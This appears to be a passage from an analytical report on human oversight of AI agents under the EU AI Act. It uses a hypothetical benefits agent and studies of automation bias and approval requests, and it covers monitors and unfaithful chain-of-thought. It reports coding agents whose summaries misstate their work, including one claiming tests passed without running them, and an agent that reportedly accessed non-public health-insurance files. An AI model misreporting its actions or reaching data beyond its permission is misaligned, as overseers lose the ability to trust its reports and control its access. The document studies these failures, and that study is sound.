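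Providers mostly assess their own compliance with the Act, and outside assessment is compulsory only in limited circumstances, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The Act does not generally require an authority to approve a system before it goes on the market. The company that sells the housing-benefit agent would normally decide for itself whether a caseworker can oversee it effectively.

### The deployer's duties

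Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The first three resemble the data protection authorities' test for meaningful involvement in a decision. "Support" is broader and could include enough working time, although the article does not say so. If it does include working time, a municipality that gives one caseworker 400 files a day breaches its duty as a deployer, regardless of how the provider built the system.

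Deployers must also monitor the system, following the instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the caseworker discovered that the agent had been treating people as uncooperative after writing to their old addresses, the municipality would probably have to stop using the agent until the fault was fixed, as well as correct the files.

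Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty suits a scoring tool that receives a fixed set of data better than it suits the housing-benefit agent, which chooses which registers to query. An income register can be representative of the city's residents and still list a job that one of them left in the spring. Deployers must keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. A municipality whose agent runs on the provider's servers should settle by contract who holds the logs.

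Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. This addresses part of the applicant's problem, because a general notice when she first applies for the benefit might reach her even if the later letter does not. Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it is missing.

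Some organisations do not realise that these requirements apply to them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes this misconception under the heading "That is the vendor's job". The article reflects the experience of one practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act, not a survey.

### Must deployers carry out the measures the provider specifies?

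Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act requires providers to design for oversight and tell deployers what measures to take, but does not require deployers to implement those measures. They argue that deployers' general duty to follow the instructions for use "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and that the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and suspension when risks arise. On their reading, deployers' only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people.

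If they are right, the Act has a serious gap. A provider could specify that a caseworker must open the register entries before approving a suspension, and the municipality could lawfully skip this step as long as it had appointed somebody competent.

The wording of Article 26 suggests otherwise. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to *ensure* that they use the system in accordance with its instructions. Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to describe the human oversight measures under Article 14. Together, these provisions oblige a deployer to apply the oversight measures in the instructions, as it must follow the rest. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Article 13(1) for the deployer's duty to follow instructions, but that duty is in Article 26(1). Article 13(1) concerns the transparency that providers must build into their systems.

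Paragraph 3 strengthens this reading. It leaves the deployer free to decide how to use its own staff and equipment when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The municipality may choose which caseworker does the checking, on which screen and when. There would be little reason to protect this freedom if the municipality could also ignore the measures. Article 27 supports the same reading. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, and the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight according to the instructions.

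The Act makes the deployer's duty to implement the provider's oversight measures less clear than it should be. It never states that duty directly, although its drafters could easily have done so. Paragraph 3 only sets out what the other duties leave untouched and imposes no duty of its own. The word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 also leaves room for argument about expensive measures. Gardhouse and colleagues start from roughly this premise, but it does not support their conclusion that no such duty exists.

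Their criticism of the quality of the instructions is more convincing. A deployer's duty to follow the instructions achieves little if they merely recommend "appropriate human oversight". A provider has a commercial reason to write them vaguely, because an agent that needs several caseworkers saves less money than one that needs none. Vague instructions might put the provider in breach of Article 14(3), which requires measures commensurate with the risks, but the municipality would still have followed them.

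The provider may also lack the knowledge to write better ones. Many agents run on another company's language model, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough for the kind of oversight Article 14 describes. The supplier of the housing-benefit agent could test how often the agent misjudges an outdated register entry, but it may be unable to explain why, or to predict whether the model's next version will do so more often.

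### Which agents the rules cover

The Act does not define "AI agent". The European Commission states in its question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, and an agent with an interface usually counts as an AI system. The rules for both general-purpose AI models and AI systems therefore apply. The Commission calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary" because the technology is changing quickly.

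Whether an agent is *high-risk* depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain how to apply this test. Three points in them are particularly relevant to agents.

A general-purpose system can be high-risk even if no one designed it for a listed use. If its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. A company that sells an office agent for "any administrative task" might have to comply with Article 14, even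 if most of its customers use the agent to book travel.

Second, human involvement does not change a system's classification. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a lawyers' summary. A conscientious caseworker's involvement may take the municipality's decisions outside Article 22 GDPR, but the municipality's agent remains high-risk, and the AI Act requires human oversight for that reason.

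The Commission also wants to assess linked systems together. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines do not allow providers to avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts, and they apply the same principle to agents that coordinate their actions. Components may stay outside the high-risk rules only if they are genuinely separable, do procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Suppose one agent collects documents, another looks for undeclared income and a third drafts the decision. On this reading, the first agent is not exempt just because its work is preparatory. If the three agents are one system, it seems to follow that the caseworker must be able to oversee what they pass to one another as well as the final draft.

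A deployer can also become a provider. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, warns that this can happen when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, or creates its own agent for one. If the municipality built its benefit agent on an ordinary office assistant, it would have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 itself. The amended Article 25 obliges the original provider to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The municipality would then have to fulfil all of a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to do so.

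Article 14 does not apply to agents outside the listed uses, such as the research-group lead's correspondence agent and the vending-machine agent. More worryingly, it also does not apply to an agent that maintains a retailer's customer database and has permission to delete it, provided its supplier has properly excluded high-risk uses. Autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs but does not make a system high-risk, so the Act is narrower here than the Commission's ethics and science advisers would like.

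Other parts of the Act still apply to such agents. The Commission mentions the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and the transparency duties for agents that interact with people or generate content. It adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the EU designates it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. A voluntary code of practice for those developers lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, but according to Gardhouse and colleagues, it offers little concrete guidance on how to respond and does not discuss model-level emergency stops.

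The boundary of the high-risk category is uncertain. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The study predates the final Act and the draft guidelines, so the figure may now be lower. But agents add further difficulties. For example, an agent that analyses leases is probably not high-risk when a property company uses it for internal administration, but it may come close to evaluating evidence for a court once a lease is in dispute.

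### Guidance and standards that are still missing

The guidelines on classification are not final. The European Commission extended the comment period from 23 June to 23 July 2026, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft in early September. The final version will not bind courts, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* predicts that the authorities enforcing the Act will use it as a benchmark.

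These guidelines also cover only whether a system is high-risk. In the draft, the Commission announced further guidelines on complying with the requirements, which would naturally include an explanation of Article 14, but it gave no date. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, matches the parts of the article to practical steps. A national guide can help providers, but it cannot settle what "effectively overseen" means throughout the EU.

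Technical standards are meant to supply much of the missing detail. A *harmonised standard* is one that European standards bodies have developed at the Commission's request and that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on providers' quality management. The rest were still in development, so there is no harmonised standard for human oversight.

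The standard on oversight may not settle much when it is published. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard on accuracy contains metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. The oversight standard could similarly contain guidance on designing a review screen but no figure for how many files one person can review in a day.

### Does the text require review of every step?

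The housing-benefit agent takes about 10,000 steps a day. If Article 14 requires a person to review every step, the municipality cannot lawfully use the agent in a way that saves work. But the article adds very little to the applicant's protection if it requires only a stop button and a competent employee on site.

The case for step-by-step review starts with point (d), which refers to the system's output and to "any particular situation". The Act's definition of an AI system includes decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments among its outputs. A letter to an applicant and a suspension both fit this description, so an agent produces many outputs in one run. An overseer cannot decide to override an output she does not know about. Paragraph 1 also requires that people can oversee the system during use, so a monthly log review would come too late. Paragraph 3 ties oversight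 to the level of autonomy, so it would be strange for greater independence to exempt a system from close review.

Several features of the text count against this reading. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be *enabled* to do the five things "as appropriate and proportionate", and being able to override any output does not imply a duty to examine every one. Point (e) provides for a way to interrupt the system, which would have little purpose if the system needed permission for every step. Recital 73 refers to informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene", which a person who must approve each step would not have to make.

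Paragraph 5 is perhaps the best argument that the Act generally lets high-risk systems act before a person confirms their output. For remote biometric identification, it prohibits any action until two people have confirmed the match, and it introduces this rule with the words "in addition". If paragraph 4 already required a person to confirm every output of every high-risk system, paragraph 5 would add only a second person. It reads much more naturally as an exception to a general rule that systems may act first.

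The text therefore does not require review of every step. But the stricter reading still has some support, because an ability has to exist when the overseer needs it. If the agent completes a run in four minutes and the caseworker first sees it the next morning, she was never able to override the suspension and can only reverse it. Reversal is one of the options in point (d), and for many steps it is enough. If the agent assigns a file to the wrong category, for example, she can change it back.

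When a step has serious effects that nobody can fully undo, the overseer keeps control of the outcome only if the agent waits for her decision. Suspending a payment is such a step when the applicant's rent is due, since restoring the payment two months later may not restore the tenancy. Article 14 can therefore require approval requests for some steps, though not for all, but this is an inference that neither the article nor the Commission's draft states. A provider might instead set limits in advance, for example by denying the agent any power to suspend payments. Whether it could rely on them depends on how much of the oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use" such limits can replace.

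In the example, the agent would have to pause eight times a day, once before each proposed suspension. The caseworker would not have to approve the other steps, but she would need to be able to open any of them during the run, including the step 4 query that returned a job the applicant no longer had.

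## Seeing and understanding a chain of steps

If the housing-benefit agent has to pause before a suspension, the caseworker can refuse it. But whether she has a reason to refuse depends on what she can find out about the 21 steps before it. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to monitor a system and interpret its output. Researchers who study operators of automated systems call much the same thing *situation awareness*. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as knowing what has happened, what it means and what could come next. Officials who worked with scoring tools often lacked this awareness too.

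### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to an official account from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), the model ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019, before the authorities paid out rent and childcare benefits. Employees assessed the selected applications by hand, and the model made no decisions about entitlement, so a human was always in the loop.

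This did not stop the tax authorities from falsely accusing tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and disproportionately many from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the affair. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax office's handling of childcare benefits was unlawful and discriminatory, according to *Algoritmes en discriminatie hebben hoofdrol in privacytoezicht*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management.

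The officials reportedly received risk scores without the reasons for them. Official papers suggest that a better screen would not have solved this. An annex in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, states that nobody could isolate the effect of a single indicator on a score, because the model weighed indicators in combination and one could strengthen or weaken another. The indicators also changed over the years, and each person's score depended on how everyone else scored. The ministry itself therefore could not have told an official why a particular mother had a high score. When Parliament asked for the model, the ministry replied that it could not readily turn the software into readable documents, according to a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen.

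A description of a risk group does not adequately explain an individual's score. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, quotes the descriptions behind one set of risk scores for housing benefit claimants. The high-risk group is "typically couples between ages 35-54", many of them out of work or working part-time. A council officer who reads this learns what sort of household tends to score high, but not why a particular claimant did. Big Brother Watch also says that officers could raise a score but not lower one that looked wrong.

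### Logs and the agent's own reports

The most reliable record of what an agent did is the *log*, a list of the steps it carried out. The software around the language model writes the log as each step happens, so the log does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

The housing-benefit agent adds about 10,000 entries to its log every day, and no caseworker can read them all. The log also contains only what the agent did. The entry for step 4 shows a query to the income register and the job the register returned, but not that the agent never checked whether the job had ended. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, warns that a supervisor may see only the final output while another company holds the logs that explain it. The report also points out that a detailed audit trail is itself a form of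 surveillance. A full log of the benefit agent would hold the income, address and correspondence of every applicant in the city.

Most people therefore read the summary that the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical summary made four claims about them. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

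A summary has to leave things out, so this figure alone is not alarming. The more worrying result is that a language model given only the report scored just 0.20 when it tried to list the kinds of action in the log, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports were also hardly thinner (by 1.6 percentage points) in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code, so an overseer cannot treat a thin report as a sign of trouble.

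Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

$$C(R,P) - C(R,L),$$

where $C(R,P)$ is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the plan, and $C(R,L)$ is the corresponding share for the log. A positive result means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. The median was exactly zero, so reports do not drift in general. But the value rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The reports were least like the work in the sessions where a reader most needed to know that the agent had changed course.

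This is good evidence about coding agents, but it may not carry over to a benefits office. One product accounts for 83% of the sessions, and the measure is coarse because it covers only four claims per report. The evidence also does not establish that the agents misreported results; establishing that requires checking individual claims. The study checked 99 claims by hand against the logs and found support for 36. These 99 were cases that simple matching rules could not settle, so the proportion is weak evidence about reports as a whole. In one unsupported claim, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

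The sentence "the applicant failed to cooperate" has the same weakness, since no step in the run established that the letter had reached her.

### Stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a *chain of thought*, looks like the explanation that the Dutch officials never had. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

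One common test is to slip a hint into a question and, when the hint influences the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Another test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the written reasoning to reach it.

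Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys these tests, describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one type of hint. The paper also cites evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the chain of reasoning. Most of this work uses exam-style questions and models that have since been replaced. It gives no figure that a municipality could apply to its agent, but it is reason enough not to accept the agent's stated reasons as a record of what happened inside the model.

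*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into words as the model generates each piece of text, and trains a second program to detect where the stated reasoning differs from that activity. The researchers report that the method also works on other datasets and model designs. A municipality that rents its model from a company would normally have no access to the internal activity, so the provider would have to do this work.

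Even perfectly faithful reasoning would not be enough for oversight. Suppose that at step 4 the agent writes, "The register shows a current job that the applicant has not declared, so I will request payslips." This may be why it sent the letter. The reasoning does not mention the age of the register entry because the age played no part in the decision. *Lie to Me* reports that recent research draws a similar distinction: a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

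The overseer may not get to see the model's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained a separate record of the model's thinking, and the typical entry was 40 characters long. The researchers took these entries to be condensed versions of the original.

### Alerts and late discovery

With alerts, the overseer can skip most of the reading, because software notifies her only when a run meets a condition that somebody chose beforehand. Narrow conditions take up little of her attention. In the same collection of coding sessions, 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. An alert on each would have interrupted somebody about once every 310 actions.

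However, nothing outside the condition triggers an alert. No plausible rule about dangerous actions, for instance, would alert the caseworker to the register query at step 4. Organisations also filter what their systems flag. The Dutch benefits office did not send every high score to an official, according to a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. It left out applications in which nothing had changed, those with an objection already under way and those that staff had recently checked. The office had sensible administrative reasons for this, but officials saw only a selection of the model's output.

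When no alert fires, it can take a long time to discover a problem. On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reportedly accessed non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI reportedly learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. If the municipality took six working weeks to notice a fault in its benefit agent, the agent would by then have handled 12,000 files and proposed 240 suspensions.

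### How small errors accumulate

A provider might truthfully advertise that its agent gets 99% of steps right. For a scoring tool, the same rate would mean one mistake in a hundred cases, but an agent has to get every step in a run right.

If each step is sound with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the probability that a run of $n$ steps contains no error is $0.99^n$. For 50 steps this is about 0.605, so roughly four runs in ten contain at least one error. The housing-benefit agent takes about 25 steps per file, which gives a probability of about 0.78. On an ordinary day, about 89 of its 400 files would contain a faulty step. For a 50-step run to have a 95% chance of containing no error, the provider would need each step to be about 99.9% reliable.

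The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. In real runs, one faulty step can make later ones go wrong, as the outdated job did, so that errors cluster in fewer runs. If all the errors fell in the same runs, 99% of runs would be clean and the rest would be wrong from beginning to end. An agent can also notice a mistake and correct it, and many mistakes do no harm. The calculation therefore does not predict how many applicants will suffer, but it does show why an overseer should ask for error rates per run. An auditor who samples 100 steps and finds one faulty might reasonably be satisfied, without realising how many files contain a fault.

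### Steps that are each defensible

An agent can also do harm when none of its steps contains an error. Baum and colleagues give a hypothetical but plausible example, returning to the research-group lead whose agent manages her correspondence. Over a week, the agent turns down meetings for good reasons: the time is taken, the topic is peripheral, or it does not recognise the person asking. Because students tend to ask at short notice, most of the refusals fall on them. The lead considers mentoring one of her main duties and would object if she saw the pattern, but she cannot see it from any single refusal.

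The same could happen with the housing-benefit agent's letters. Suppose 100 of the 400 applicants each day were born abroad, and the population and income registers often spell their names differently. The agent requests documents whenever the registers don't match, which is reasonable. It writes to 50 of these 100 people and to 30 of the other 300. If one letter in ten goes unanswered and every unanswered letter leads to a proposed suspension, the caseworker receives eight proposals a day.

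| Applicants | Files a day | Document requests | Proposed suspensions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Born abroad | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Born in the country | 300 | 30 | 3 |

An applicant born abroad is five times as likely as other applicants to receive a request, and five times as likely to face suspension. The caseworker can examine all eight proposed suspensions carefully and find that each follows from a real discrepancy and a missed deadline. She might notice that five of the eight concern people born abroad, but on a single day that could be chance. The pattern is much clearer in the requests, which she never sees. Of the 80 letters, 50 went to people born abroad, whereas an even spread would have sent them 20.

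Scoring tools can also hide such patterns. A Dutch government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen explains that an individual risk score gives little information, and that the model's results become clear only across a larger group of applications with high scores. Officials made that comparison at the request of an advisory committee in November 2019, the last month in which the model ran.

The comparison is harder to set up for agents than for scoring tools, where an analyst can compare groups using a single column of scores. The burdens an agent places on applicants are spread over letters, deadlines, extra queries and delays, and two similar applicants may go through different steps. Someone has to decide what to count before using the log to compare groups. Jenkins and colleagues add that a biased search result early in a run can shape later steps in ways that are difficult to trace to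 any one component.

The AI Act gives the municipality little help with that decision. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act's logging duty does not specifically address unequal treatment. The assessment of effects on fundamental rights might cover it, but they describe that assessment as one-off or periodic, and an agent's behaviour can change between assessments.

Privacy rules can limit what overseers see. After the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch benefits office blocked its employees from looking up applicants' second nationality. This keeps officials from holding nationality against an applicant, but it also keeps them from noticing if the people they refuse have a second nationality in common. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, in which different people have access to different parts of the record. An auditor could then compare groups while the caseworker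 saw only what her file required.

### Better displays and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to show the overseer more, in a form she can use. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that operates a web browser in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent with its existing display, which lists steps, summaries and screenshots. They found it wordy and tiring, and they missed small errors with real consequences. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

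The second study compared ways of condensing the record. Participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's process recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is only suggestive. Perhaps more usefully, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A caseworker could easily say the same after reading that the agent checked the registers, wrote to the applicant and waited for a reply.

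For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds using the old display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% against 73%. Confidence rose, especially among participants who had accepted a wrong answer, where it went from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With twelve participants, all these estimates are uncertain, but the rise in confidence is still a warning that a tidy display can reassure people without making them better at the task. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as complete also received one.

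Even with the improved display, each task took an average of 221 seconds. At that rate, the caseworker would need more than 24 hours to check one day's 400 files, but she has only eight hours. The study's tasks were short questions about prices and places, and a benefit file with 25 steps is unlikely to take less time.

Another approach is to have software pick out what the caseworker should check. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark for *monitors*, AI models that search an agent's record for consequential decisions that the user should verify. Part of the benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor is given only what came before the objection and has to find the decision and the evidence for it. Sun and colleagues also propose using fixed rules to sort the record into episodes, each linking a request, the agent's actions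 and its response, with every item connected to its source. This improved most results, but none of the eight models, several of them recent, scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures for the real sessions, well short of a perfect score. A monitor of this quality could direct the caseworker to some of the choices that matter, but she could not assume that the rest of the file was sound.

Sirkkavaara's *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, argues that software should permit each consequential action, refuse it or pass it to a human, and record the reason. Sirkkavaara promotes his own tool for this, so he is not neutral. Remy Wehrung replied that supervising every action could amount to permanent suspicion, and that banks do not review every keystroke their employees make. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and send only a small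 fraction to a person. Banking is a fair model for catching a single suspicious payment, but it works less well for the 50 document requests, because each would pass with a good reason on record.

A list of assumptions beside the draft could have helped the applicant in the original example. It could have included "still employed, according to a register entry from before the spring" and "lives at the address in the population register". The caseworker could read both lines in a few seconds, and either might have prompted a phone call. To see the pattern in the document requests, a manager would need a different view, such as a weekly table of letters by group, which would take a few minutes to read. But neither the list nor the table exists until someone thinks to ask for it, and the list will omit any assumption that the agent never wrote down.

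## Judging each step: over-reliance and approval requests

Suppose the caseworker's screen now lists the assumption "still employed, according to a register entry from before the spring". She can read it in two seconds, but she also has to decide that it matters, with a finished draft beside it and after a morning of proposals without errors. This requires her to judge for herself, which Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues count as part of self-control.

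In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them with the rare emergencies that demand the most skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents and claim that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their claim is about months and years of use, while most experiments cover a single sitting. Even in that time, people often judge a machine's proposals poorly.

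### Too much reliance, too little, and the selective kind

Automation bias includes a tendency to discount information that contradicts the system's output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. The caseworker makes an error of *commission* if she approves a suspension even though the outdated register entry is in front of her. She makes an error of *omission* if she overlooks an underpaid applicant because the agent did not flag the file. Approval requests can prevent only errors of commission, and they may encourage errors of omission by leading her to assume that everything else is fine.

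The opposite mistake is to dismiss good advice. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*, and it is common among people who have just seen a system get something wrong. A caseworker who catches the agent making a mistake on Monday may reject correct proposals for the rest of the week.

*Selective adherence* means following advice when it matches what one already believes about a group and ignoring it otherwise. It is hard to detect because the overseer's average rate of agreement can look normal. Suppose the caseworker accepts the agent's proposals against applicants born abroad but telephones other applicants before deciding. She overrules the agent often enough to satisfy an auditor, but her overruling makes the treatment unequal because only the other applicants benefit from it.

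### Experiments with one recommendation at a time

In *Disparate Interactions*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked several hundred people recruited online to read profiles of criminal defendants and predict how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a computer-generated risk score, of the kind American courts use, still predicted less accurately than the score alone, so on balance their departures from it reduced accuracy. They could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. The score also influenced them unevenly, raising their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, so judges may behave differently.

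Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, with 605 participants, they compared how far people followed an algorithm's prediction and an equivalent one from a human expert when other evidence contradicted it. They found no automation bias, meaning that participants trusted the algorithm no more than the expert. Participants may still have weighed the advice poorly. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

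In the third experiment, conducted shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, 1,345 civil servants showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a generic system that discriminated, and others came from a system programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

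In an earlier account of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, wrote that the overseers had largely ignored the advice, which makes automation bias a poor explanation for the result. The overseers failed to tell good advice from bad, which can happen at any level of reliance. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

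The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when they held a more favourable view of AI, or when a correction took extra effort. In the housing-benefit example, approving takes one click, while refusing may mean a phone call, a search for the new address and a note for the file.

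Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Poland, where job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined the help they could get. Clerks were free to change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The first two have nothing to do with whether the software was right, so the low override rate doesn't show that it was nearly always right. Under the SCHUFA judgment, such a low rate would be strong evidence that the profile itself counted as the decision.

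### How developers treat approval requests

Agents give people something new to judge, the approval request, in which an agent pauses and asks a person for permission to take its next step. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these requests comes from software developers, who have used agents more than any other profession.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Many developers avoid these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed approval or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

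People let agents run without approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic usage study in which new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being in the loop) to intervening when something goes wrong (being on the loop).

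Interviews with 17 experienced developers make this reading plausible. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that these developers set controls beforehand, plan the work together with the agent, watch it in real time and review the results. Someone who has switched off approval requests may still be doing any of these.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a script may give the script's name but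 not its effect on the user's files.

If 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so an approval rate of 97% is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Anthropic adds that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are evidently willing to say no. But a developer may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, and the comparison does not show how many dangerous commands users approved. Measuring that requires knowing beforehand which requests are harmful.

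### What happens when a request is a bad one

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A language model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out blocked 89% of the same commands.

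Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably check more carefully, so 13.6% may well be too pessimistic. Low stakes do not readily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes did not change. Some of the decline could still reflect differences between testers, because those who click fastest also get through the most requests.

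Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval request helps. In their running example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. The caseworker faces the same difficulty when the agent asks her to approve step 22.

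Eighty unpaid volunteers judged twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Each participant used one of four displays. Each display in the table contains at least as much information as the one above it.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
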